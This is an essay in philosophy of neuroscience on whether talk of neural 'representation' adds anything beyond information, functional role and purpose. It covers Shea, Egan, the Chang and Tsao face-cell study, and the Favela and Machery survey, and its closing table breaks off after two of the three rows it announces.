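Shea replies separately to two versions of the objection. In the first, the critic explains each piece of behaviour by whichever correlations, correspondences and purposes are relevant to it, and ignores that they tend to occur together. Shea objects that such explanations are too complicated and miss a pattern. When natural selection favours an outcome, it often goes on to favour ways of producing that outcome in more circumstances, and learning does the same within a single life. A very common way to produce an outcome in many circumstances is to have internal states that track the surroundings. These properties therefore cluster, and someone who finds a few of them in an animal has reason to expect the rest.

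For example, a biologist who sees a chickadee find its hidden food from new starting places can expect that finding food has shaped this behaviour through selection or learning, and that the bird's brain contains states that depend on where the food is. Words for natural groups are useful for the same reason. Someone who learns that an animal has fur can expect it to feed its young on milk. On this view, "representation" is more like "mammal", which names features that go together for a reason, than like "widow", which only abbreviates a definition.

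In the second version, the critic accepts the cluster and all the inferences it supports, but refuses to call its members representations. Shea answers that this critic has conceded everything that matters and is only disputing a label. If so, people who use the word gain only a label, since the critic can make the same prediction about the chickadee under another name. Shea's two answers give a good reason to have *some* word for the cluster, but they don't show that the cluster involves anything beyond information, functional role and purpose.

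### One distant cause, many movements

Shea has a further argument, which is that content unifies events that a step-by-step causal account keeps apart. The rifle, whose firing pin Ramsey used as his example of a mere relay, is a case where this does not happen:

1. The user's finger moves back.
2. The trigger moves back.
3. The firing pin shoots forward.
4. The charge ignites.
5. The bullet flies off.

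If we say that the moving pin represents that the user has pulled the trigger, and that it orders the cartridge to fire, we only give step 3 a new name. The explanation still has the same steps in the same order and covers exactly the same cases.

Shea describes a monkey that is rewarded for choosing whichever of two collections has more objects. In its parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, one group of cells is more active the more objects one collection contains, and another group does the same for the other collection. Shea calls these groups registers. The monkey takes the collection whose register is more active. It can do this with many visual patterns and with sounds, and it can reach for its choice with many different movements. Shea calls this "bridging", because the explanation connects a distant cause to a distant outcome across many stimuli and movements.

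Suppose the left bucket is fuller in 20 arrangements of objects, and the monkey can reach into it with 10 different movements, depending on where its arm is. A full list of what the monkey might do has 200 entries. The statement that it reaches into the fuller bucket covers all 200, and also predicts what it will do with an arrangement that is not on the list. Shea compares describing only the movements to watching a teenager's thumbs on a phone without seeing the screen. The thumbs seem to move at random until we see what the character in the game is doing.

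This unity can explain something even if it isn't a cause. Shea borrows an example from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in which a square peg will not go into a round hole of the same area. The peg's squareness explains this, although the real causes are arguably the physical properties of the wood where it meets the edge of the hole. Shea thinks content explains behaviour at least as well as squareness explains why the peg doesn't fit, and leaves open whether content is also a cause.

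Bridging is a matter of degree. Shea imagines a thermostat that senses both sunlight and the expansion of metal, and controls both a radiator valve and an air vent. By his theory it arguably has representations, because different inputs and outputs serve one outcome. But he concedes that mentioning them would explain little or nothing more than an ordinary causal account. The bacteria with magnets have no representations by his theory, because they do not reach oxygen-free water in enough different ways.

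The monkey's case shows that an explanation has to mention things outside the animal, but not that it has to mention content. "It reaches into the fuller bucket" doesn't mention any internal state. We can add that the registers' activity rises with the number of objects, however the monkey senses them, and that the more active register determines the reach. This covers the same 200 cases. Egan (2020) makes essentially this reply in *Content is pragmatic*, agreeing with Shea that a full explanation must cite the correlation between the internal state and the distant condition, but denying that calling the state a representation of that condition adds anything essential. That seems right. Bridging is a good argument against describing only neurons and muscles, but descriptions that use information and purpose also mention distant things.

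### Egan's theory and gloss

Egan has also developed a general account of what scientists are doing when they attribute content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, divides a computational explanation into a "theory proper" and an "intentional gloss". A gloss here is an informal characterisation. The theory proper has three parts:

- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes
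- the algorithms, structures and processes that compute it
- the "ecological component", which is mostly facts about what the internal states reliably vary with in the system's normal surroundings

Egan's usual example is the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of early vision. In this theory, the visual system smooths the image and then computes how sharply its brightness changes from place to place. This can help to find edges. For example, a row of six points might have brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. For each of the four inner points, adding the brightness of its two neighbours and subtracting twice its own gives 0, 40, −40 and 0. The change from positive to negative marks where dark meets light.

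The same arithmetic could find a sudden change in a row of loudness readings. So Egan treats the function computed, but not "edge", as essential to the mechanism. Egan does allow the states a "mathematical content", meaning that we can map them to numbers. An adding machine, for instance, is one whose physical states we can map to numbers so that the states for 2 and 3 together cause the state for 5. Egan excludes "cognitive content", such as an edge, a face or a fly, from the theory.

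The ecological component then explains why computing this function helps the animal. Where animals live, sharp changes in brightness often occur at the boundaries of objects. According to Egan, the three parts of the theory are enough to explain why the animal usually sees what is where and why it sometimes fails to.

The gloss connects the computation with the ability researchers want to explain, which they usually describe in terms such as "seeing" or "knowing where the cup is". It also helps them follow how events outside the animal change states inside it. Early in a project, a term like "edge detector" can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet. Which gloss is best depends on the researcher's aim. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment may say that its cells represent flies, while someone studying how its visual system works may say they represent small,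 dark, moving things.

Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, summarizes the 2025 book in three claims. First, treating a state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Third, attributing content always serves a practical purpose. Egan accepts that content lets us tell when a visual system is accurate and when it is mistaken, but holds that a state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss.

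The book compares this with measurement, as Orlandi (2026) explains in a review of it, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*. When we say that an object's temperature is 20°C, we locate a physical property on a scale of numbers, but we do not suppose that the object is related to the number 20. Similarly, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in that person. Orlandi doubts that the comparison works, because we can choose freely between Celsius and Fahrenheit but are much less free to choose which belief a person has.

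Orlandi also thinks that Egan infers too much from the frog's signal having no single definite content. Some uncertainty about what a state represents does not show that it represents nothing, or that our interests decide what it represents. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where.

Shea likewise argues that facts, not interests, determine the content. In Shea's reply to Egan, a cell fires when a rat is at a certain place in a maze, where there is a black dot on the floor. The firing correlates both with being at that place and with being near a dot. But when the rat set off in a certain direction and found food, it succeeded because of where it was. The dot helps explain this success only if we add that such dots are a sign of that place. By the same reasoning, a fly's being black has never caused it to nourish a frog. Shea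 compares this to weighing, where scales tip because of an object's mass, even though heavier objects are usually bigger.

This reply is good but incomplete. What nourishes a frog does not depend on anyone's interests, but neither does the fact that darkness and movement make its cells fire. Shea ties content to the causes of success, while Neander ties it to the causes of the state. Egan can accept both sets of causal facts and still ask why one set rather than the other should determine the content.

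Shea also replies that correlations do not explain why some of the outcomes a system reliably produces count as successes. Egan's list does have this gap. A theory with only a function, a mechanism and some covariations could describe a monkey that takes the fuller bucket and one that takes the emptier bucket, but it would not specify which was doing well. A description of purpose fills the gap, since the monkey got rewards for taking the fuller bucket. We can add this fact to Egan's theory proper without adding content.

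Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, raise a different objection, that Egan cannot treat internal states as real and their contents as mere gloss, because scientists use the contents to identify the states. They point out that a brain does not come with its computational parts marked, so experimenters look for signals that vary with a cue, a stimulus or a movement. Experimenters provisionally suppose that a signal represents what it varies with, then revise their ideas about both the signal and its content. They might start with one cell's firing rate and end with the timing of spikes or a pattern across a population. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, similarly argues that views like Egan's either fail to capture what scientists do or amount to realism or to doing without representations.

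How a discovery was made need not determine what the resulting theory says, though. Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory might describe a piece of neural tissue in purely causal terms. Egan seems to expect this. Chirimuuta's *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* quotes a passage from the 2025 book saying that representation and content will "eventually drop out" of a naturalistic explanation of our abilities. Mace and Roskies do show that without the gloss, researchers might never have found the state that the finished theory describes.

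### Two kinds of face cell

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's two conditions for content to belong to the theory proper but argues, against Egan, that a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets them. First, content must be essential, which means that scientists distinguish states partly by their content. For Egan, a state with different content, or none, would then be a different type of state. Heemskerk takes this to require that a change in content would also change what the system does or how it does it. Second, content must be naturalistic, which means that a natural relation determines it, not the researcher's convenience.

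Chang and Tsao studied how cells in the inferotemporal cortex encode faces. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 faces from an online database. The positions of the landmarks gave each face's "shape". Its "appearance" was what remained after accounting for shape, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They then used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most across a set. The first component of shape, for example, combined changes in hairline, face width and eye height. They kept 25 components each for shape and appearance, so they could describe any face with 50 numbers.

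Next, they generated new faces by choosing these numbers at random, and recorded how single cells responded. Averaging the faces that made a cell fire gave its "axis", a second list of 50 numbers showing how strongly each component affects the cell. The cell's response then depends on the dot product of the two lists:

response = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

where the x's describe the face and the a's describe the cell's axis. On average, a cell responded to about six of the 50 components. In two neighbouring face areas, known as ML and MF, most cells responded to shape. In a third area, AM, most responded to appearance, though each region contained some cells of the other kind. From about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face that a macaque was looking at very accurately.

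A version with one number for shape and one for appearance shows how the two kinds of cell differ. Suppose a shape cell has the axis (3, 0) and an appearance cell has the axis (0, 3). When the face has shape 2 and appearance −1, the shape cell fires 6 above its average and the appearance cell fires 3 below its average. If the face gets a tan that changes its appearance to 1, the shape cell's firing stays the same, but the appearance cell's rises to 3 above its average.

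Heemskerk argues that content is essential here because the two kinds of cell compute the same function, a dot product, and Chang and Tsao tell them apart by what they encode. Heemskerk anticipates the reply that the axis is part of the function, and answers that only the cell's responses to real features of faces determine the numbers in the axis, since no mathematical principle does.

But two functions can differ regardless of how anyone discovered their coefficients. Given the same face, one cell's function yields 6 and the other's yields −3, so they already differ mathematically. The mathematics doesn't include the fact that the first number describes the shape of a face, and Heemskerk is right that we could not explain face recognition without this fact. Egan's ecological component seems designed to supply this kind of fact.

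Heemskerk replies that the ecological component includes far too much. Faces usually appear along with hands, so the cells' activity also varies with the presence of hands, which have nothing to do with recognising a face. Two limits, what the earlier stages of the system can detect and what the later stages can decode, narrow the possibilities without any help from the researcher. Suppose that a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells it feeds respond to every rate above 50 as they do to 50. The rest of the brain could not use this neuron to tell the two colours apart, although an experimenter recording from it could.

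These limits improve on covariation alone and meet much of the second condition. The evidence is still incomplete, because Chang and Tsao mainly showed what they themselves could decode from the cells. Heemskerk acknowledges that their hypothesis about what the brain decodes needs more testing. The limits also rule out some familiar claims. Chang and Tsao define "shape" precisely but not "face", so Heemskerk concludes that describing these cells as representing faces is only a gloss, much as Egan would.

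The first condition is harder to meet. To show that a change in content would change the system, Heemskerk imagines that all faces become as flat as a mannequin's but each gives off its own sound, and that the cells come to respond to the sounds. Either the animal can no longer recognise faces, or it recognises them in a new way. But the cells' inputs and the way the brain uses them have changed, and those causal changes would be enough to explain the difference in performance. A better test would change only the content, but the two limits make this impossible because they tie the content to what the system can detect and decode. Content is then essential only because it is a combination of information and functional role.

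The two limits also do not explain how a cell could be wrong. If noise raises the shape cell's response from 6 to 9, a later stage that divides by 3 will compute a shape of 3 when the real shape is 2. We can call this an error if the later stage is there to recover the shape of the face, but that is a claim about purpose. The study gives very good evidence about which features the cells track, but it does not settle whether the cells' content is anything more than this tracking.

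### What the word does for researchers

Even if content is not part of a finished theory, talking about representations might help scientists build one. *What are representations for?* (Cao 2022), a set of slides for a workshop in Dublin, asks why we need representations if we can describe the brain and behaviour in purely physical terms. One possible answer is that representations connect facts about wiring with facts about psychology and behaviour. Another is that the word "representation" is a practical shorthand for very complicated combinations of physical states.

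Cao quotes a textbook passage that shows how useful a shorthand could be. An eye has about 100 million light receptors, and identifying a friend's face from a list of every receptor's voltage would be very hard. The face can also produce an enormous number of different lists, depending on the light and the angle. No one could write out all the states that go with the face, but "the states that represent the friend's face" refers to them in a few words. "The states that normally occur when the friend's face is in view" would do almost as well, so this supports having a short name, but not specifically one that attributes content.

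The word "representation" also draws attention to one cause among many. In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Chirimuuta asks what caused a particular neuron in the visual cortex to fire. The answer could be the cells that feed it, the cells that feed those, the chemistry of the spike, the light on the retina, or an object across the room. Neuroscientists who want to know how an animal copes with its surroundings are mostly interested in the object. Saying that the neuron represents an edge lets them focus on the edge and ignore the other causes.

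Chirimuuta compares this with the biologist Ernst Mayr's two explanations of why a warbler leaves on migration on a certain day. One cites changes in the bird's hormones, and the other cites the food available where it is going. The second explanation leaves out all the physiology, but without that explanation we would not understand why warblers migrate. Measures of information favour the nearest cause, so choosing the distant one needs some other justification. In the warbler's case, the justification is the purpose of migration.

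Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, objects that simplification is only a fortunate side effect. Cognitive scientists set out to explain how behaviour depends on distant things, and a description of the neural chain alone would explain something else. Chirimuuta replies that researchers simplify for this very reason, so the two disagree mainly about what follows. Coelho Mollo takes the success of explanations that mention representations as a reason to believe, cautiously, that representations exist. Chirimuuta prefers to let neuroscientists use the term for their own purposes without settling that question. The success of these explanations does support belief in something, but in content only if content contributed to that success.

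Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* gives the most detailed account of how the word "representation" could help even if it doesn't refer to any special property. Richmond suggests that thinking of one thing as representing another lets scientists use the structure of the second as a model of the first. Philosophers usually assume instead that explanations in terms of representation work by attributing a special property to the brain, and then try to define that property.

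An engineer building a computer thinks of its circuits as representing logical operations, and of high and low voltages as ones and zeros. The engineer uses this to work out how to connect the circuits. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach could work in reverse. They would guess what its inputs and outputs stand for, propose a function such as adding numbers, and then look inside for parts that carry out the steps of addition.

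Researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sky, ask what astronomical relationship a certain pin and slot in it represents. The usual answer, an irregularity in the moon's motion, gives them a precise model of how the pin should move. Richmond says that the model would be just as useful whether or not the device really represents the moon in a philosopher's sense. Similarly, if a neuroscientist says that the hippocampus contains a map, geometry suggests which cells should be active together and how their activity should change as a rat moves.

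Such a model can also be wrong, so researchers need to test whether the system has the structure they have projected onto it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops an account of what it takes for a system to carry out a given computation. Roughly, changes to the parts of the system must have the effects that the corresponding changes to the computation would have. If a circuit computes "and", for example, switching off one input should turn off its output when both inputs are on, and should make no difference when the other input is already off. This is a test of functional role. The paper discusses the role of representation as a further matter, in connection with generalisation and prediction.

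Others doubt that the word brings even these benefits. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report an argument by John Krakauer, a neuroscientist, and William Ramsey that we can explain and predict just as much by calling a neural state a "causal mediator", meaning something that passes on a stimulus's effect to a response. This is plausible for existing results. For example, everything that stimulating area MT showed about monkeys judging moving dots fits this description. The argument is less plausible for deciding what to investigate next, because "mediator" suggests looking only for a cause and an effect. Calling the state a "map" also suggests looking for distances, routes and shortcuts.

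### Explaining success by accuracy

We can test whether explanations by accuracy need content by trying to paraphrase them. When the toy detector strikes at nothing, we might say that it failed because its state was false. Without the word "false", we could say that the state was on, that this makes the device strike, and that a strike catches something only if there is a target. The two explanations rely on the same facts and make the same predictions.

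The first version may even seem emptier than the second. Shea mentions Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection to theories like Millikan's. If content is just the condition for success, saying that a strike succeeded because the state was accurate is rather like saying that a pill put someone to sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. Shea does not think such explanations are completely empty, but tries to make them more substantial by also requiring the state to correlate with the condition. The correlation gives us some reason to expect the state to be accurate, but the paraphrase can include the correlation too.

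The monkey's registers are a harder test because their level matters. Suppose a register normally fires 10 times a second for each object. With five objects on the left and six on the right, the registers should fire 50 and 60 times a second. If the left one fires 80 times a second instead, the monkey reaches left and gets nothing. We can say the monkey overestimated the number on the left. We can also say that the left register was at the level that normally goes with eight objects, that the monkey takes from the side with the more active register, and that it gets a reward only for choosing the side with more objects.

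Now suppose that the right register is also 60% too high and fires at 96. The monkey overestimates both numbers but still reaches right and gets its reward. It succeeds because it is correct about which side has more, not because it is accurate about each number. The paraphrase allows the same explanation, since raising both levels by the same proportion keeps them in the same order.

The paraphrase gets longer when a system works in several stages. In one of Shea's examples, an animal gets a reward by basing its reach on the direction an object is moving. One internal state depends on the colour of surfaces and another on movement in small parts of the scene. Together they produce a third state that depends on the direction of the whole object. The reward doesn't depend on colour, but a mistake about colour can lead to a mistake about direction, and so to a failed reach.

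Without content, we have to say that the first state was in the condition that normally occurs with red surfaces, although the surface was green, and that this put the third state in the condition that normally occurs with leftward movement, although the object was moving right. In a system with 50 such stages, hardly anyone could follow the explanation. With content, we can describe each stage as a conclusion from the previous ones and look for the first one that is wrong. This is probably the greatest practical advantage of the word "representation", and it matches the second use that Egan gives for a gloss.

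One state can also guide many kinds of behaviour. If a rat is at the west end of an arena but its brain is in the state that normally occurs at the east end, we should expect it to go the wrong way for food, for water and for its nest. We can predict all three errors from "the rat is wrong about where it is". We can also predict them from the longer description of the state, provided that it includes the fact that all three kinds of behaviour use the state and succeed only if the rat is in the east. The word "representation" reminds us to look for these failures together, but does not explain why they occur together.

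These paraphrases succeed because what they have to explain is a strike, a reach or a wrong turn. Sometimes the thing to explain already involves content. People wearing prism glasses reach to the left for a cup on the right, and may also say that the cup looks as if it is on the left. We can explain the reach, and perhaps the mouth movements that produce the words, by information, functional role and purpose. How the cup looks to them is a further question, and the answer "on the left" can be true or false. Egan replies to a similar point that the theory can leave content out even if we describe the ability it explains in terms of content. That may be possible, but a paraphrase that left out how the cup looks would answer a different question.

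## What loose use of the word costs, and whether to keep it

The word "representation" can make a long explanation easier to follow, but only if readers know which meaning is intended. "This area represents faces" might mean that a decoder can detect faces from the area's activity, that the activity helps people recognise faces, or that the activity can be right or wrong about whether a face is there. Baker, Lansdell and Kording found that neuroscientists rarely present evidence of correlation, causal role and teleology together. A reader who assumes the strongest meaning therefore usually assumes more than the evidence shows.

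### A survey of what researchers mean

The best evidence about how researchers understand the word comes from *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023). Favela and Machery described invented experiments and asked how well certain words fitted the results, rather than asking for definitions. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then recruited participants by advertising online and sending 14,338 emails, mostly to researchers in the United States. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, leaving out careless answers and disciplines with too few participants.

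Each participant took part in four studies. In a typical one, they read that someone had looked at pictures of faces and houses while researchers recorded activity in the fusiform face area. They saw a graph of that activity, then rated their agreement with six statements, which said that the activity represents the stimuli, is about them, identifies them, carries information about them, responds to them or processes them. The scale ran from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), with 4 as neutral.

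| Topic | What the participants read | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The recording came from one neuron, or from a whole area | No detectable difference |
| Specificity | The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces; there was no clear difference among neuroscientists |
| Functional role | The activity correlated with faces, or it also belonged to a wider network | No detectable difference |
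| Error | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

Neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the activity responds to the stimuli, processes them or carries information about them. For "represents", "is about" and "identifies", their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around that average rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. In the study of scale, wording accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ratings, and the participant's discipline for only 0.3%.

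The preference for causal wording was not perfectly consistent. In the same study, neither neuroscientists nor psychologists rated "processes" detectably differently from "is about". A very large majority in all three disciplines also answered yes when asked whether cognition involves representations, even though they hesitated over a textbook example.

The result about functional role is easy to overstate. Mentioning the wider network slightly affected the combined ratings of the six statements (p = 0.009, above the 0.005 threshold Favela and Machery had set) but had no detectable effect on "represents" alone. However, belonging to a network is weak evidence that activity does anything for face recognition. Telling participants that silencing the area stopped people from recognising faces would have been a better test. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, adds that the study concerned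 causal role, not purpose. Baker suggests comparing activity in a small process found in one species with activity in a large, evolutionarily old one, which participants would be more likely to connect with survival.

### Unclear, confused or only cautious

In *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, Favela and Machery call the concept unclear because researchers seem to have no settled view of what makes a brain state a representation. They also call it confused because researchers who won't say that the brain misrepresents a house seem to treat representations like smoke, which is a sign of fire but cannot misrepresent it.

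The second conclusion is the weaker one. In a comment on the summary, a reader, Lizzie, suggested that scientists might want to know much more about a brain area before saying it had made a mistake. Machery conceded that the data could not rule this out, though he thought it relevant that the face area is so well known for processing faces. A single response to a house might also be noise, which few people would call a representation of the house.

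Caution could also explain the neutral answers. Someone who thinks that a representation needs information, functional role and purpose should neither agree nor deny that a mere correlation is one, since the missing evidence might exist. Such a person would naturally answer 4, so the neutral answers are compatible with a very strict concept as well as a vague one. The specificity result counts slightly against this explanation for psychologists, because they were more willing to say "represents" when the response was only to faces, although such specificity is a fact about information alone.

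Middlebrooks (2025), in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, brought Favela and Machery together with Egan, Cao and Krakauer, who had written replies to them. Krakauer argued that a survey makes people draw distinctions that they ignore at work. Inman Harvey, who also commented on the summary, noticed that some researchers use representations to explain cognition, while others regard representation as something to be explained. Both groups would answer yes to the general question without realising how much they disagree.

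Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the survey, accepts that the word does not neatly separate representations from other brain activity, but denies that this makes it useless. Scientists who study misinformation borrow models from the study of viruses, and engineers use the mathematics of fluids to study traffic jams. Asking engineers whether they agree that traffic is a fluid would be a poor way to judge the value of these ideas.

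*Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) develops this objection and instead recommends experiments that change the concepts people use and measure how their work changes. It describes a study by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people who had read about what the parts of a system were for judged causes differently from people who had read about its mechanism. A similar experiment could give two groups of neuroscientists the same recordings, describe them as representations to only one group, and compare the follow-up studies each group proposes.

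Richmond is right that the survey cannot show that the concept is useless. But calling brain states representations is riskier than describing traffic as a fluid. Everyone knows that traffic is not a fluid, so no one infers that it has all the properties of one. Many neuroscientists believe that brain states really are representations, and a reader can't easily tell which consequences of the word an author would accept.

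### Three inferences the word invites

The most common bad inference is that the brain uses information because we can decode it. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, Fallon, Ryan and colleagues give the example of a central pattern generator, a circuit of nerve cells that produces a rhythm such as walking. The activity of single cells in it may correlate with the position and speed of a leg, so someone could say that they represent the leg, but the circuit can drive the leg without an explicit representation of it. Recent recordings have found activity all over the brain, even in early sensory areas, that correlates with actions, choices and alertness. If correlation were enough, nearly every area would represent nearly everything an animal does. The silencing of LIP, discussed earlier, showed that activity can correlate strongly with a choice but reveal little about what causes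 it.

Favela and Machery think one dispute will continue until the concept of representation is clearer. Brain areas that control movement are sometimes active when people think about what words mean. Some researchers conclude that this activity is part of the concept a word expresses, while critics call it a side effect. But experiments seem able to settle much of this dispute without a better definition of "representation". If disrupting these areas makes people worse at understanding the words, the activity is not just a side effect. If it doesn't, and no other area has taken over, the activity is probably a side effect.

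A second mistake is to infer from an effect on behaviour that a state has a particular meaning, or any meaning at all. Baker and colleagues, in their 2026 review, point out that a stroke or random noise in a frog's brain might change how the frog responds to prey for reasons unrelated to anything the brain activity is about. Stimulating exactly the right cells might instead make the frog react as if a worm were there. Both cases would show that the cells matter for catching prey, but only the second gives a reason to connect their activity with worms. Even that would not settle whether the content is "food" or "small moving thing". Krakauer, who treats stroke patients, similarly notes that neurologists know which injuries take away language, but that this alone explains little about how language works.

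The third inference is from neural signals to thoughts. Krakauer compares two kinds of research that use the same method. Physiologists who study the stretch reflex find that a sensor in a muscle responds to the muscle's position and speed, but they hardly ever say that it represents them. Researchers who find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex during a difficult task do use the word "represent", although their evidence is no better. Machery thinks this difference in usage is plausible and could be tested by analysing published papers.

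The change of wording matters because people also use "representation" for what someone has in mind when they plan a route or imagine a building. Krakauer quotes a paper that says neurons "represent the formation of decisions". This suggests that we have begun to explain how a person decides, when the finding may be only that some activity varies with the choice. Cao worries about philosophers who take reports of neural representations as scientific support for what they say about conscious thought. Egan thinks the most flagrant misuse of neuroscience is to claim that it has shown how brain states can be about things.

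Egan doesn't think this makes the word pointless, because neuroscientists need to connect the causes they discover with the abilities they want to explain. Researchers who study digestion have no such need, because nobody expects a stomach's output to be a *reasonable* response to its input. Egan thinks neuroscientists literally mean a causal or informational relation when they use the word. Machery objects that participants in the survey readily accepted causal descriptions but hesitated over "represents", so they can't have meant the same thing by both. This is a good objection to Egan's claim about meaning, but it doesn't affect Egan's explanation of why people use the word.

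### Five proposals

Favela would drop the word. *The Untenable Status Quo* (Favela and Machery 2022), a draft of the survey article, argued that the concept should be reformed or eliminated, while the published version took no side between reform and elimination. Favela's best argument replies to Cao, who lists several legitimate meanings of "representation". Favela asks why, if the word can mean this or that, we don't just say this or that. The survey suggests that neuroscientists would be comfortable with the alternatives, and they already have mathematical tools for describing neural activity as a dynamical system. But dropping the word would remove a convenient way to trace an error through many stages of a system. Favela and Machery concede that dropping it may be impractical because it is so widespread.

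Krakauer would reserve the word "representation" for mental representation. A person can imagine a shape and then alter it, as they might alter a drawing, and Krakauer has seen patients lose this kind of ability while their language remained intact. The ability is real and needs explaining, and calling a correlation in the brain a "representation" too makes the explanation seem closer than it is. Krakauer expects neural evidence to help choose between psychological theories, but does not expect the final explanation to be in neural terms.

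It is less clear which states Krakauer would call representations. He compares a memory that nobody is recalling to a file on a closed computer, which contains the information needed to produce a document but isn't one yet. Cao and Machery reject this, and Machery replies that a map of Paris buried in a garden is still a map of Paris. Krakauer at one point calls representation a conscious moment of use, but later accepts unconscious representations. The warning about borrowing the name of what we want to explain is still a good one and doesn't depend on this definition. *Representation crisis* (2024), a reply to the survey from researchers who emphasise the body and culture, would restrict the word differently. It treats mental representations as meanings that whole people develop during their lives in a society, and denies that neural processes are computations.

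Baker would keep the word "representation" for cases where there is enough evidence, or enough agreement, to attribute more than a causal role. Researchers would need to consider how evolution, development and learning determine what brain activity is about and when it is in error. Psychology has to explain people's mistakes and fantasies, and Baker doubts that causal descriptions alone can do this. Baker accepts that if scientists had no interest in content that can be false, they should stop talking about representations. The proposal would give the word a definite use but make it rare, because researchers seldom have good evidence about the purpose of a small group of cells, and philosophers who agree about the purpose may still disagree about the content.

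Cao would allow several meanings, as long as people keep them apart. Computer scientists call any activation in a network a representation of its input, and neuroscientists often use the word for the overall pattern of activity in a population of cells. Neither group is necessarily making a claim about thoughts. On Cao's view, the word does harm only when people switch meanings mid-argument. Krakauer replies that people do switch when one word has such different meanings, and says students have told him the word confuses them. Both nonetheless signed the essay by Fallon, Ryan and colleagues, which proposes a catalogue of the word's meanings so that authors can choose a more specific term.

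Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that "representation" has to stay ambiguous while research proceeds. Neuroscientists want to explain how brains perceive, remember and decide, but they do not yet know whether the explanation will involve single cells, networks or changes over time. Defining the word precisely now might exclude the right answer. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa do, however, reject using it merely to gain professional attention.

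Machery goes further and thinks loose concepts help science because they let ideas move between fields. Molecular and behavioural biologists, for instance, can discuss genes with each other without sharing an exact definition. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go?*, calls such looseness a sad fate for a concept as important as representation.

Uncertainty about the final theory is a good reason not to impose a definition, but a much weaker reason to be vague about a particular result. In Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's own example, pressing on a closed eye makes people see flashes of light because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that these cells represent light and not pressure, since only the response to light helps us see. But we can already say, without a theory of representation, that the cells respond to both and that their purpose is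 to help us see by responding to light.

Cao's proposal seems the most workable for science as a whole, provided that authors say which meaning they intend. Once they have, the word "representation" will often be unnecessary, which makes Favela's question hard to avoid. The word is most useful where an author means that a state can be false, which is the use Baker wants to keep.

### Information, usable information and used information

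Cao and Richmond also contributed to the 2026 review, in which Baker and colleagues divide the uses of the word into three levels. Each level suits different research, and they do not regard the higher ones as better. A disagreement about whether something is a representation may disappear when the two sides notice they are working at different levels.

At the level of *information*, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Researchers can claim that a feature is available in a brain area or a layer of an artificial network, and can study how efficiently the state encodes it. They cannot claim that the state has one content rather than another, that it is ever wrong, or that anything depends on it.

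At the level of *usable information*, the information must also matter for some goal or be in a format that the system could plausibly read. Researchers can then say how a system *might* perform a task and call some responses errors. Suppose an electrical socket that looks like a face causes the same activity as a real face. The activity carries only the information that there is a face or something like one. But if we assume the task is to find other people, we can say the activity misrepresents the socket as a face.

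The weakness of claims at this level is that the researcher decides what the task is. Someone who describes it as finding face-like patterns would count the same response as correct, and nothing at this level determines which description is right. These claims also don't establish whether the system uses the information.

At the level of *used information*, a state must affect later processing or behaviour. Showing that it does helps researchers say how the system actually performs the task and which state caused a particular mistake. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, for example, they can look for the state that had the effect a real object would normally have. Intervening on the state gives the best evidence, but changing the stimulus can help too. If frogs attack cardboard shapes that move like worms as readily as they attack worms, their attacks probably depend only on features the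 two share.

Claims about how a state is used still do not determine its content, and they leave out states that have no effects yet. Someone may memorise the sound of a foreign sentence long before understanding it, and the memory will guide their replies only once they have learned more of the language. For studying how people learn, calling the memory usable information is more helpful than ignoring it until it is used.

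At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster on the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Some said that they thought about use but published about usable information, or thought about usable information but published about information. Nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one at which they thought. The sample was small and self-selected, but the poll suggests that some researchers know their evidence doesn't fully support what they believe. Readers may not notice this gap if "representation" is used for both levels.

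The scheme has no separate level for purpose, so a state can reach the highest level without any evidence of what it is for. Goals do help to determine what counts as usable, and some researchers who study use also ask whether selection explains a state's role. Baker and colleagues also accept that theories of consciousness, belief and understanding may need a richer concept than any of the three levels provides. The scheme would probably leave out Krakauer's mental representations too.

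### One sentence in three vocabularies

Baker and colleagues give this example of a typical claim about usable information: "Face/nonface, but not individual face identity, is represented in the fusiform face area". They add that a linear decoder can read the face/nonface distinction from brain scans. We can replace the quoted claim with three sentences, one about information, one about functional role and one about purpose.

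| Vocabulary | Rewritten sentence | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | From scans of this area, a linear decoder can tell whether someone is looking at a face, but not whose face it is | The decoding results, for this kind of scan and decoder |
| Functional role | Activity in this area helps people to recognise faces | Not the decoding results, but the effects of damage and, less consistently, of stimulation |
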